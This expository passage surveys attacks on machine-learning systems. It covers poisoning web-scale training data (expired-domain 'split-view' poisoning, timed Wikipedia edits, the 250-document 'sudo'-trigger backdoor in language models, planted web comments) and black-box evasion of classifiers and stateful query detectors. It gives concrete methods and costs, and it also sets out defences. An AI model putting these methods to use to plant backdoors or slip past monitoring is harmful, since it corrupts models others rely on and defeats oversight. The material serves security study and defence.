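Many companies train models on data from the web, where almost anyone can publish. Whether this makes poisoning realistic depends on how much of the data an attacker has to change. Raff and colleagues call poisoning unrealistic, partly because they assume it takes a lot of data. In most of the poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues compared with practice, the attacker changed 10 to 30% of the training set, which no outsider could do to a collection of billions of documents. Other researchers reply that a few hundred examples may be enough, and that outsiders can cheaply get that many into a public collection.

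### Buying addresses that a dataset still lists

A large collection of captioned images is often only a list of web addresses and captions, and people who want to train on it download the images themselves. The maintainers don't distribute copies because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Someone who downloads the images years later may get different ones from those the maintainers saw. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this difference.

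The attacker downloads the public list and looks up every domain name on it. Some names have expired because their owners stopped paying for them. The attacker checks which of these are for sale, ranks them by the number of listed images per dollar, and buys the highest-ranked first. The attacker's server then answers every request for those images and can send any picture the attacker likes. The captions stay the same because they are part of the list.

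At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have given an attacker control of at least 0.01% of the images in any of the datasets the team examined. That is about 41,000 of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or 0.1% of a newer dataset, COYO-700M, on the day it was released. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some of the domains hosting its images expired during that time.

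The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To count such downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without sending any images. They identified more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

They also tested whether such a small share has any effect. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. Attacks meant to make the model give a particular picture a chosen wrong label succeeded 60% of the time, and those meant to have a picture classed as not safe for work succeeded more than 90% of the time.

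The team found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack, but the search could easily have missed one. By August 2022, 183 million of LAION-400M's images had changed since the dataset's release, mostly for ordinary reasons such as resizing. The team could look closely at only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved.

A maintainer can prevent the attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the image changes at all. After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the most popular download program, an option to check them. But requiring a match can discard much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, an older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would discard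 the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them probably harmless. That may be why three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

### Editing Wikipedia at the right minute

An attacker who cannot buy a website may still be able to edit one for a few minutes. Wikipedia forbids automated copying of its live site, so people who train models download a snapshot, which Wikimedia makes twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a false edit that is on a page when the snapshot program reaches it stays in that snapshot, even if a volunteer removes it from the live site a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

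The program takes nearly a day to copy English Wikipedia. Several copies of it run side by side, each working through its share of the articles in a fixed order and at about the same speed every time. An attacker can therefore predict from the previous snapshot when the program will reach article i:

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ′ − t₀′).

Here t₀ is the time the new snapshot starts, which Wikimedia publishes. The previous snapshot started at t₀′ and reached the article at tᵢ′. Wikimedia doesn't publish tᵢ′, but the attacker can narrow it down by checking which edits got into the previous snapshot and which came just too late. Most of the team's predictions were within about 30 minutes of their best later estimate.

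A volunteer may undo an edit made too early before the program reaches the article, and the program will miss an edit made too late. The team calculated from 18 months of edit records that about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. An attacker who tried every English article once, with the best timing, would have got a false edit into about 6.5% of them. For 35 other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

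These are estimates, because the team made no edits. The team also acknowledges that Wikipedia would probably limit or ban an attacker long before the attacker had tried every article. An attacker who needs only a few hundred articles is less likely to be limited or banned.

The team calculated that Wikimedia could protect 89.5% of articles from an edit at a random moment by copying them in random order over 24 hours. Wikimedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors make in that time. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report any change to the snapshots.

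### 250 documents

Both routes give an attacker a small share of a very large collection. It was unclear whether that share is enough to poison a language model until October 2025, when researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment yet on the question. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received half or twice that amount.

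The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. Digital Watch's *Study warns that LLMs are vulnerable to minimal tampering* gives "sudo" as the trigger. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

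To measure this, the team compared the perplexity of the models' text with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 documents had 420,000 tokens in total. The table compares this fixed amount with what the attacker would need if success depended on poisoning a percentage of the training data. The last row uses 0.1%, the share that Zhang and colleagues poisoned in an earlier study.

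| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share taken up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed for a share of 0.0035% | 250 | about 5,400 |
| Documents needed for a share of 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

If an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a larger training set gives no extra protection. The larger model would be about 22 times as hard to poison only if the attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data. More data may even help the attacker, because a developer who collects more text has to draw on more sources that outsiders can write to. By the earlier estimate of 6.5%, an attacker would have to make about 3,800 well-timed edits to get 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles, although volunteers would probably notice random tokens faster than they notice the average false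 edit.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the extra clean text by learning from fewer examples. The simple formula for a backdoor in a downloaded model gives another reason, since clean examples don't change b, the weight that responds to the trigger. In a real network, however, clean text does have some effect. When the team trained poisoned models on clean text for a long time afterwards, a similar backdoor that switched the language from English to German slowly weakened.

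The same reasoning does not apply to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Such an attacker has no trigger and has to shift weights that every clean document also affects, so the proportion should matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that it does. They replaced part of a training set with corrupted text and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. It approximately followed

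Δ ≈ Cεᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. A percentage is therefore a reasonable measure for general sabotage but can badly understate the danger of a backdoor.

### From a planted comment to a finished model

The backdoor in the 250-document study makes a model write gibberish on command, which few attackers would want. Anthropic's summary limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues also produced a harmful backdoor, but only in fine-tuning, where they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse dangerous requests unless a trigger followed them. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000. An outsider can't normally add examples to a fine-tuning set, but a contractor who supplies them can.

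The study's team put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, whereas an attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. The team also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined both obstacles. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training collection, so they looked at comment sections across the rest of the web. Out of 181,857 pages from a public web archive, 3.4% had comments. The researchers replaced comments in saved copies of these pages with their own text and ran the pages through the tools that Dolma 3's makers use. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for format, language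 and quality. Multiplying the three gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

so about 0.13% of attempts end up in the training data. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of these have no comment section, and an attacker who skipped them would need to post about 6,300 comments. That is well within reach of automated spam software, though sites that block such software would raise the number.

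However, a planted comment had 37.5 words on average, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 study had 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would work as well as 250 long documents. If the total amount of text matters rather than the number of documents, the attacker would need roughly 8,400 comments in the training data and would have to post more than 200,000 to get that many included.

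Graf and colleagues then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text with planted claims that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.001% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's brand in 63.7% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Ordinary instruction training removed most of the effect, bringing the figures to 53.6% and 51.3%. The larger models kept less of the effect than the smaller ones.

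Many developers now have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. Rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks like the one in the 2025 study, while about two-thirds of the planted claims survived in recognisable form. A developer that rewrites all its web text would therefore probably stop the best-known version of the attack, but it can't rely on rewriting to stop an attacker who plants plausible sentences.

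Backdoors may survive later training better than opinions do. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that one type of backdoor, planted in pretraining, survived three stages of clean training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and that the attack worked better in larger models. A second design left a much weaker backdoor. The experiment poisoned 0.1% of the data, about 29 times the share that 250 documents made up of the smallest model's training data in the 2025 study. The result is good evidence that a pretraining backdoor can last, but it does not show that one made from 250 documents would.

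### A shared model on a billion phones

The sceptics have better evidence from federated learning, which trains one model on data that stay on many people's devices. A server sends the current model to a selection of phones. Each phone trains it a little on its owner's data and sends back an update (the change in the weights). The server averages these updates into the next model. Google's keyboard, Gboard, learns to predict the next word this way. Every phone's owner in effect supplies training data, so poisoning looks easy.

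Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that earlier studies assumed attackers could control far too many phones. Leading attacks assumed control of up to 25% of devices, which is 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations. Drawing on earlier surveys and discussions with people in the field, they set the practical limit at 0.1% for an attacker who only feeds false data to the phones and 0.01% for one who breaks into them and rewrites the updates they send. Even 0.01% of a billion is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at their estimate of about $25 for a cheap phone. The attacker would also need engineers to keep up with changes to the app, and a team with that much access could make more money by stealing passwords.

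They then tested attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of models trained by plain averaging, with no defence.

| Data | No attack | False data on 0.1% of devices | Rewritten updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

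Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust on this evidence. That description fits the results for false data but overstates the robustness to rewritten updates. They write elsewhere that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a company, and two of the three falls in the last column are larger than that.

The case for simple defences is more convincing. In norm-bounding, the server measures the length ‖u‖ of each update u and, if it exceeds a limit τ, multiplies the update by τ/‖u‖. This limits how far any one device can pull the average. With existing defences in place, attackers who controlled 1% of devices lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Limiting how many examples each device may contribute also worked well against false data.

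The paper covers only general sabotage, not backdoors, so it does not contradict the 250-document result. It also assumes that the company already blocks mass fake accounts. An attacker who can register accounts cheaply does not need to buy phones, so a per-account limit protects much less.

### Users who supply their own labels

Users can also influence training without federated learning if a company retrains its model on what they do. For example, a chatbot's developer may use people's ratings of its answers to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Souly and colleagues cite work by Rando and Tramèr on planting a backdoor by poisoning such preference data. A user can submit dishonest ratings without access to the developer's computers, but the developer decides which ratings to use.

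At the payments company, a fraudster could put an odd delivery note on honest purchases, which nobody would dispute, and hope that the detector learns to associate the note with legitimate purchases. Making 250 such purchases at €5 each would cost only €1,250, although the figure of 250 comes from research on language models and may be quite wrong for a fraud detector.

However, cheap, ordinary purchases would probably have little effect on the detector. In the simple model of a backdoor, a payment that contains the trigger changes b in proportion to σ(s) − y, the gap between the predicted probability that the payment is legitimate and the label. The detector may already assign an ordinary small purchase a 99% probability of being legitimate, so the gap is only 0.01. If it assigns a payment a 60% probability, the gap is 0.4, and the payment changes b forty times as much. At the start of training,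 about six such payments have the same effect as 250 ordinary ones.

The fraudster should therefore use their own cards to make payments that look suspicious but still get through. A shopper can't easily tell which payments will do this, but a dishonest shop can, because it sees the score. It could send payments from its friends' cards, adjust the amounts and addresses until the score is just below the refusal threshold, and wait sixty days. Each payment would then help train twelve monthly models.

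This attacker fits none of the poisoning rows in the earlier table of requirements. The shop cannot read the training data or choose a label directly, but it can create examples whose labels it can predict. It also has an account, a bank connection and a contract, so the company could identify it more easily than an anonymous commenter.

### Records of where data came from

The signatures that Raff and colleagues recommend and the hashes that LAION's maintainers added do not help with a comment or purchase that was poisoned from the start. For those, the company needs a provenance record of where each example came from, when it arrived and who or what labelled it.

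With such records, the payments company can limit how many examples any one account contributes. If a backdoor requires 250 purchases and the training program uses at most ten from each account, the attacker needs 25 accounts, with cards and addresses that are not obviously linked. A limit of 1% of the data per account would not stop this attack, because 250 purchases are far less than 1% of a year's payments.

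Provenance also makes the damage easier to repair. Suppose the company notices in October that stolen cards keep getting through with the same delivery note. It can return to the data from February, before the first poisoned purchase, but it loses eight months of information about new kinds of fraud. If it knows which accounts sent the note, it can delete their payments and keep the rest. The developer of a large language model has a harder choice, because removing the documents may mean repeating the whole training run.

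That makes checks before training more valuable. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comment sections, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot new text from users. These measures use what the developer knows about the source. Checking only the content can fail even when the defender knows the attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that none of eleven methods of filtering or rewriting a fine-tuning set reliably removed the poison. They recommend combining provenance with tests of the finished model.

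Testing each supplier's data separately can also miss a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the same model had written while under instructions to answer in German. Every request for a list contained the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, whose requests contained other names or none, it answered in German 72% of the time if a question mentioned Michael, and never on control questions. They argue that a model cannot learn that the name matters until it sees similar examples without it. A company that buys data from two suppliers could therefore train a test model on each batch, find nothing wrong with either, and still create a backdoor by combining them.

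## What an outsider can do with queries and substitute models

An attacker who poisons the fraud detector has to wait for the next retraining, and perhaps for several. An outsider who wants a payment accepted today has to attack the current model, usually without its weights, and can either query it or develop the attack on a substitute model. Researchers have tried both methods mostly on image classifiers, and some report success rates above 90%. Many of those rates come from conditions that a stranger attacking a commercial service would not have, although researchers have also tested some attacks in a weaker form than a real attacker would use.

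### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker with the weights can calculate the gradient. A shop that sees only the fraud score has to measure it. If lowering a payment by ten euros cuts the score by four points, the slope is about 0.4 points per euro. To do this for every property of the payment, the shop nudges property i up and down by a small amount h and calculates

slope for property i ≈ [F(x + heᵢ) − F(x − heᵢ)] / 2h,

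where F is the score, x is the payment and eᵢ is a change in property i alone. This is the method of finite differences. The slopes together form an estimate of the gradient. The shop changes the payment in the direction that lowers the score, then measures again.

Each slope costs two queries, so a payment with twenty adjustable properties needs forty queries per step. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and one step would take about 300,000 queries. An early paper, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), reduced the number of queries by two to three orders of magnitude with a method that nudges all the values at once in random directions. For each random direction u, the attacker measures the slope along u and multiplies u by it. The average over n directions,

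gradient ≈ (1/n) Σ {[F(x + hu) − F(x − hu)] / 2h} u,

gives the most weight to the directions that affect the score most. With few directions the estimate is noisy, but the attacker only needs steps that usually lower the score.

Some attacks don't use gradients. The Square Attack, for example, changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if the model's scores move towards a wrong answer.

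If the payments company rounds its score to whole numbers, the score has only 101 possible values, so a very small nudge may not change it. The shop then has to use larger nudges, which give a cruder estimate. Rounding slows the attack but doesn't prevent it.

### Searching along the boundary

A shopper who sees only "accepted" or "refused" can't measure a slope, because almost every small change to the input leaves the decision the same. *Less is More* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains how attackers get around this by replacing the decision with a distance that changes gradually. Let g(θ) be the distance that the input x must move in direction θ before the decision flips. The attacker looks for the direction in which g is smallest.

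Measuring g takes several queries. The attacker starts with the refused input and any accepted one, tries the point halfway between them, and repeats this on whichever half contains the boundary. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) describes how attacks use this measurement. OPT, an early method, repeats it in many slightly different directions to estimate which way g decreases. HopSkipJump, a later method, gets a rougher estimate with far fewer queries. It sends one query per direction and learns only whether the input at the current distance is still on the accepted side.

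The original label-only attack, from 2017, needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Later methods reduced this by a factor of 10 to 1,000. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests on a standard image classifier, OPT typically needed 9,731 queries and HopSkipJump 1,752. RayS, which changes the sign of whole rectangles of pixels, needed 328, though under a different limit on the size of the change.

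These searches suit photographs better than payments. The midpoint of two photographs is a blurred picture that a classifier will still accept as input, but the midpoint of a delivery address in Lyon and one in Prague isn't an address. A fraudster could therefore search this way only over properties such as the amount or the time of day.

Published attacks don't always do better when they can use a model's scores. Many commercial services return scores only for their most likely labels, and Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, found only one attack designed for this setting. They built a better one for a service that shows just the top label and its score, and allowed it up to 100,000 queries. A label-only attack that ignored the score mostly did better. Since an attacker can always ignore scores, the best possible attack with them must be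 at least as good as the best one without them. The result therefore suggests that researchers have neglected this setting, and it gives companies no reason to think that publishing scores is harmless.

### Building the attack on a substitute

In a transfer attack, the attacker has the substitute's weights and can compute its gradient as often as they like. They send the target only the finished input.

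A short calculation shows when this should work. Let gₛ be the gradient of the substitute's fraud score and gₜ that of the target's. The attacker moves the payment a small distance ε straight down gₛ. The target's score then changes by about

−ε ‖gₜ‖ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, the attack lowers the target's score as fast as a white-box attack would. At 60 degrees it has half the effect, and at 90 degrees it has none. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so an unrelated model is almost useless. Models that learned from similar data tend to rely on the same patterns, and similar architectures tend to combine those patterns in similar ways, which brings the gradients closer together. The match in defences also matters, as Fenaux and colleagues found when they compared defended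 and undefended substitutes.

The attacker can't see φ, but can make the attack more likely to succeed. Suya and colleagues describe attacks that use several substitutes at once, or that enlarge, rotate or otherwise vary the image while calculating how to change it. A change that works across these models or variations is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one model.

Early successes against commercial services were less impressive than they sound. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that customers trained the Google service on their own data, and that the researchers had trained it on small datasets such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The attackers therefore knew exactly what data the target had learned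 from. The 2018 paper instead used queries to attack Google Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on its own large dataset. The attack succeeded, though only as a demonstration.

### Advantages that exist only in the laboratory

Researchers usually test query attacks against a model running on their own computer because it is faster and cheaper than paying for a commercial service. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom argue in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025) that many of these tests gave the attacker advantages that a real service would not. They explain the errors in a longer paper, *Distributed Black-box Attack* (2022).

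A customer normally compresses a photograph, often as a JPEG file, before uploading it. Compression discards fine detail, which can include the attacker's changes. In several earlier tests, the attack altered the picture after compression, so none of the changes were lost. Some tests also applied the changes after shrinking the photograph to the size the model expects. That assumes the attacker knows this size, and it leaves far fewer pixels to search. One well-known attack, Bandits, sent pixel values below 0 or above 255, which an image file cannot contain.

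To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues built an image-classification service with three widely used models and ran it on Microsoft's cloud. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures with up to 1,000 queries each. The Bandits attack succeeded much less often against the service than against the same models on a local computer, and the Square Attack also did worse. The service skips many of the original pixels when it shrinks a picture. Changing a skipped pixel doesn't affect the score, so Bandits measures a slope of zero there, which doesn't help the attack.

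A third attack, SimBA, succeeded about 5% of the time both on the local computer and on Wu and colleagues' own cloud service. Compression and resizing can't explain the low local rate, so part of the gap between these results and the rates above 95% in earlier papers must have other causes, such as how large a change the test allows. Wu and colleagues used Google Cloud Vision and a competitor, Imagga, only to measure how long queries take, not whether attacks succeed. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary image handling weakens attacks, but it does not show how well Google's model resists them.

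Tests on a local model also understate how long an attack takes. A local model can answer more than 100 queries a second, whereas a cloud service typically takes half a second to two seconds per query. At that rate, a thousand queries sent one after another would take between 8 and 33 minutes. An attacker can shorten this by sending queries in parallel. With twenty at once, the average time per query fell from 447 to 56 milliseconds at Google, but only from 1.7 to 1.1 seconds at Imagga. On Wu and colleagues' own service, attacking many pictures in parallel was about five times as fast, without much effect on the attack's success. Slow answers are therefore a weak defence when the supplier has plenty of computers to handle parallel queries.

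### Substitutes against services in use

The largest test of transfer attacks on commercial services is now several years old. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the image services of Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. They combined different substitute models, training data and attack methods into 180 settings. From 200 photographs for each of two tasks, recognising objects and a person's gender, they produced 36,000 altered pictures.

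Mao and colleagues' transfer attacks did poorly on average, but every kind succeeded more often than chance would explain, and some settings worked fairly reliably. Several rules from laboratory research did not hold. Earlier work had recommended simpler substitutes, but a network of medium depth could do better than both shallower and deeper ones. Earlier work had also found that VGG-type substitutes transferred best, but against the commercial services no architecture was clearly best. Choosing a substitute with an architecture similar to the target's may still help. The services' models were of unknown design and probably much larger than any of the substitutes, so perhaps none of the substitutes was similar enough for the choice among them to matter.

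Success against such a service is also hard to define. Amazon's service labelled a picture of a baseball "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. An attack that removes only the "Baseball" label might count as a success in one paper and a failure in another.

That may partly explain the much more alarming result in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020), which reports success rates of almost 90% at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai with two queries per picture. That figure is for a single method designed for this purpose, whereas Mao and colleagues averaged over good and bad settings. An attacker's success rate is closer to the 2020 result if they can find out which setting works, and closer to the average if they have to guess. The companies have probably replaced the models since, so neither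 figure is a reliable guide to their current services.

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, studied the guesses an attacker makes when training a substitute model. They had wanted to test the models of large technology companies but didn't know how to train a substitute, because they couldn't tell where the company's data came from, which architecture it used or what share of the examples belonged to each class. The attacker's choice may match the target or differ from it on each of these three points, which gives eight cases, and a real attacker doesn't know which case applies.

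To compare the cases, the team collected pictures for three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, from both Google's and Bing's image search. After removing duplicates and mistakes, they kept 10,000 pictures per collection. They trained three architectures at four levels of class balance and ran about 13,000 tests. A mismatch in source, architecture or balance noticeably weakened the attacks. Balance is easy to overlook. For example, if one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a company may copy the fraudulent examples until they make up half of its training data. A fraudster who trains a substitute on the original proportions gets a model with a different boundary between fraudulent and legitimate payments.

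Alecci and colleagues also found that simple ways of obscuring an image, such as blurring and cropping, were effective. These don't depend on a substitute model, so a mismatch between the substitute and the target can't make them fail. Phishers had already used the same tricks successfully against the commercial detector that Apruzzese and colleagues examined.

### Tests that make attacks look weaker than they are

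Suya and colleagues' survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers helps to explain both kinds of error. They sorted the attacks by whether the attacker can send queries, how much the answers reveal, how much data the attacker has, and how closely that data resembles the target's training data. Many published attacks assume data from the same distribution as the target's, or a ready-made model trained on such data. None assumes a large collection of data that is only partly similar, although an attacker who gathers pictures from the internet would usually have that. Results for well-matched data probably overstate what this attacker can do, but nobody has designed an attack to make the most of partly similar data.

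Papers that propose a new attack can also treat older ones unfairly. One paper let its new attack use a substitute model as well as queries, but gave the older Square Attack only queries. The new attack succeeded 97.7% of the time with an average of 1,242 queries, while the Square Attack succeeded every time but needed an average of 2,317. In a 2024 poster, Suya and colleagues report that when they gave the Square Attack a substitute too, it still succeeded every time and its average fell to 117 queries. A company that had set its query limit at 1,000 because of the original comparison would have set it far too high.

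An attacker with some access to both queries and substitute models does better by combining them than by using either alone. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) combined queries with a group of substitutes and fooled Google Cloud Vision in about 400 queries.

Tests of transfer attacks can also be unfair. Researchers often compare the attacks after a fixed number of steps on the substitute, although some methods take less time per step than others. When Suya and colleagues gave each method the same computing time, some reached much higher success rates. A real attacker has no reason to stop after ten steps, because work on the substitute requires few resources and the target's owner cannot see it.

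### What a refusal costs

Counting queries treats them all as equally expensive. A site that removes nude pictures hardly notices when someone uploads a thousand holiday photographs, but it may suspend an account after a few forbidden ones. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the cost of an attack as

cost = Q · c₀ + Q_f · c_f,

where Q is the number of queries, c₀ is the basic cost of a query, Q_f is the number that the model flags as forbidden, and c_f is the additional cost of being flagged.

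Suppose an attack takes 10,000 queries, the model flags half of them, and the site bans an account after ten flags. The attacker needs 5,000 / 10 = 500 accounts to get one picture through, which cost €1,000 at €2 each. A card thief who gets five attempts per stolen card would need 1,000 cards to have one payment accepted, which would not be profitable. These numbers are close to the real ones for OPT, which needed 9,731 queries and had 51% of them flagged. In the team's tests of five label-only attacks, the model flagged at least half of each attack's queries.

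The reason is that the halving search lands on the forbidden side of the boundary about half the time. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced it with a method from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. Similarly, the attacker starts from an accepted picture and moves towards the forbidden one in tiny steps until the model flags the result. With 10,000 steps, this takes up to 10,000 queries but triggers only one flag, while the halving search takes about 14 queries and triggers about seven flags. A compromise is to take up to 100 large steps and then search the last one in 100 small steps, which takes at most about 200 queries and triggers two flags.

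The next table applies the ban after ten flags to the team's ImageNet results. Some figures are approximate because they are derived from ratios in the paper. OPT and RayS limit the size of the change differently, so their rows are not directly comparable.

| Attack | Flagged queries | Accounts needed | Queries not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, original | 4,975 | 498 | 4,756 |
| OPT, large and small steps | 1,220 | 122 | 22,000 |
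| OPT, small steps only | 686 | 69 | 1.7 million |
| RayS, original | 244 | 25 | 84 |
| RayS, large and small steps | 138 | 14 | 77 |
| RayS, small steps only | 103 | 11 | 290 |

Both new versions of RayS also stop a search early once they have found a clear improvement. In the version with large and small steps, this saves both flags and other queries, so an attacker has no reason to use the original. For OPT, going from the compromise to small steps alone saves about 530 flags but takes 1.65 million more queries. That is worthwhile only if a flag is more than about 3,000 times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary query. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that it is 1,000 to 10,000 times as bad, so either version of OPT could be the better choice.

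They also tested RayS on a commercial detector of nude pictures, using 200 images. Earlier label-only attacks on commercial services, including the case studies on Face++ and Microsoft Azure in Li, Xu and colleagues' *QEBA* (2020), had used only three to five. The original RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, and the new version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. If the detector belonged to a site that restricted accounts after seven violations, as Facebook did, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25, which is feasible at least where anyone can open one. The changes to the images were visible, because a real image file allows only whole-number pixel values and the search could not take steps as fine as in the laboratory. But someone posting a forbidden picture may not mind that if the picture remains recognisable.

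At the payments company, an accepted query also costs money, because it is a real purchase. A thief who starts at €20 and raises the amount by a euro at a time makes many small payments, any of which the card's owner might notice. Attacks that use scores usually start from the forbidden input and stay on the forbidden side until they succeed, so nearly all their queries are flagged. The company would therefore see a dishonest shop repeatedly submitting payments that are refused, even if the scores the shop receives fall with each attempt.

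### Defences that remember earlier queries

Query attacks require many similar inputs, which the defender can look for. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed that the service keep a record of recent queries, compare each new one with them and treat a run of near-copies as a sign of an attack. Defences of this type don't require a robust model, but they do have to prevent the attacker from practising on it.

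Honest users send near-copies too. A shopper whose payment fails corrects the postcode and tries again, and a subscription produces almost the same payment every month. If the payments company treats more distant inputs as similar, it catches more attacks but also blocks more honest payments. With a million payments a month, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 wrongly suspected payments. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the share of attack queries that a broad class of these similarity-based defences can detect.

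Later systems of this kind, Blacklight and PIHA, reduced the success rate of the best query attacks almost to zero. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (CCS 2023) then presented an adaptive attack that raised it to almost 100% on several datasets, with a reasonable number of queries. The attacker first sends test queries to learn how similar two inputs must be for the defence to flag them, then spaces the real queries so that they stay below that threshold but still reveal where the model's decision boundary lies. The method worked when added to six existing attacks. As with the defences against white-box attacks that Athalye and colleagues broke, good results against attackers who ignored the defence were little evidence that it would stop attackers who studied it.

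Query records are still of some use despite this finding. An attacker has to trigger the defence several times to learn its threshold, and a company can make that harder by closing accounts after each alarm. The methods for avoiding flags also conflict with the methods for avoiding detection by similarity. An attacker who approaches the boundary in thousands of tiny steps collects few flags but sends a long series of near-identical queries, which the record is meant to reveal. Debenedetti and colleagues did not design their attacks to evade such a record.

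A pure transfer attack leaves almost nothing to record, which is why Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggested combining their defence with one against transfer. Even a low success rate can be enough for this attacker. If each finished input has a 5% chance of getting through, independently of the others, the attacker needs twenty attempts on average, nineteen of which are refused. Under the ban after ten flags, the attacker needs two accounts instead of 500. A card thief with five attempts would succeed about 23% of the time. The attempts are probably not independent, since a substitute that wrongly predicts the target's response to one payment is likely to do so on the next, so the thief would benefit from using several different substitutes.

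## Why an attack on the model may fail against the system, and when it succeeds

Research on evasion usually measures how often a model gives the wrong answer. But a card thief has to fool the fraud-detection model before the company replaces it, and also get the payment past the company's fixed rules and its analysts. An attack that works every time on the model alone can fail at any of these points. How often it fails depends on how the system uses the model. In Gmail, fooling one model was more useful to an attacker because of its place in the system.

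### From numbers back to a real object

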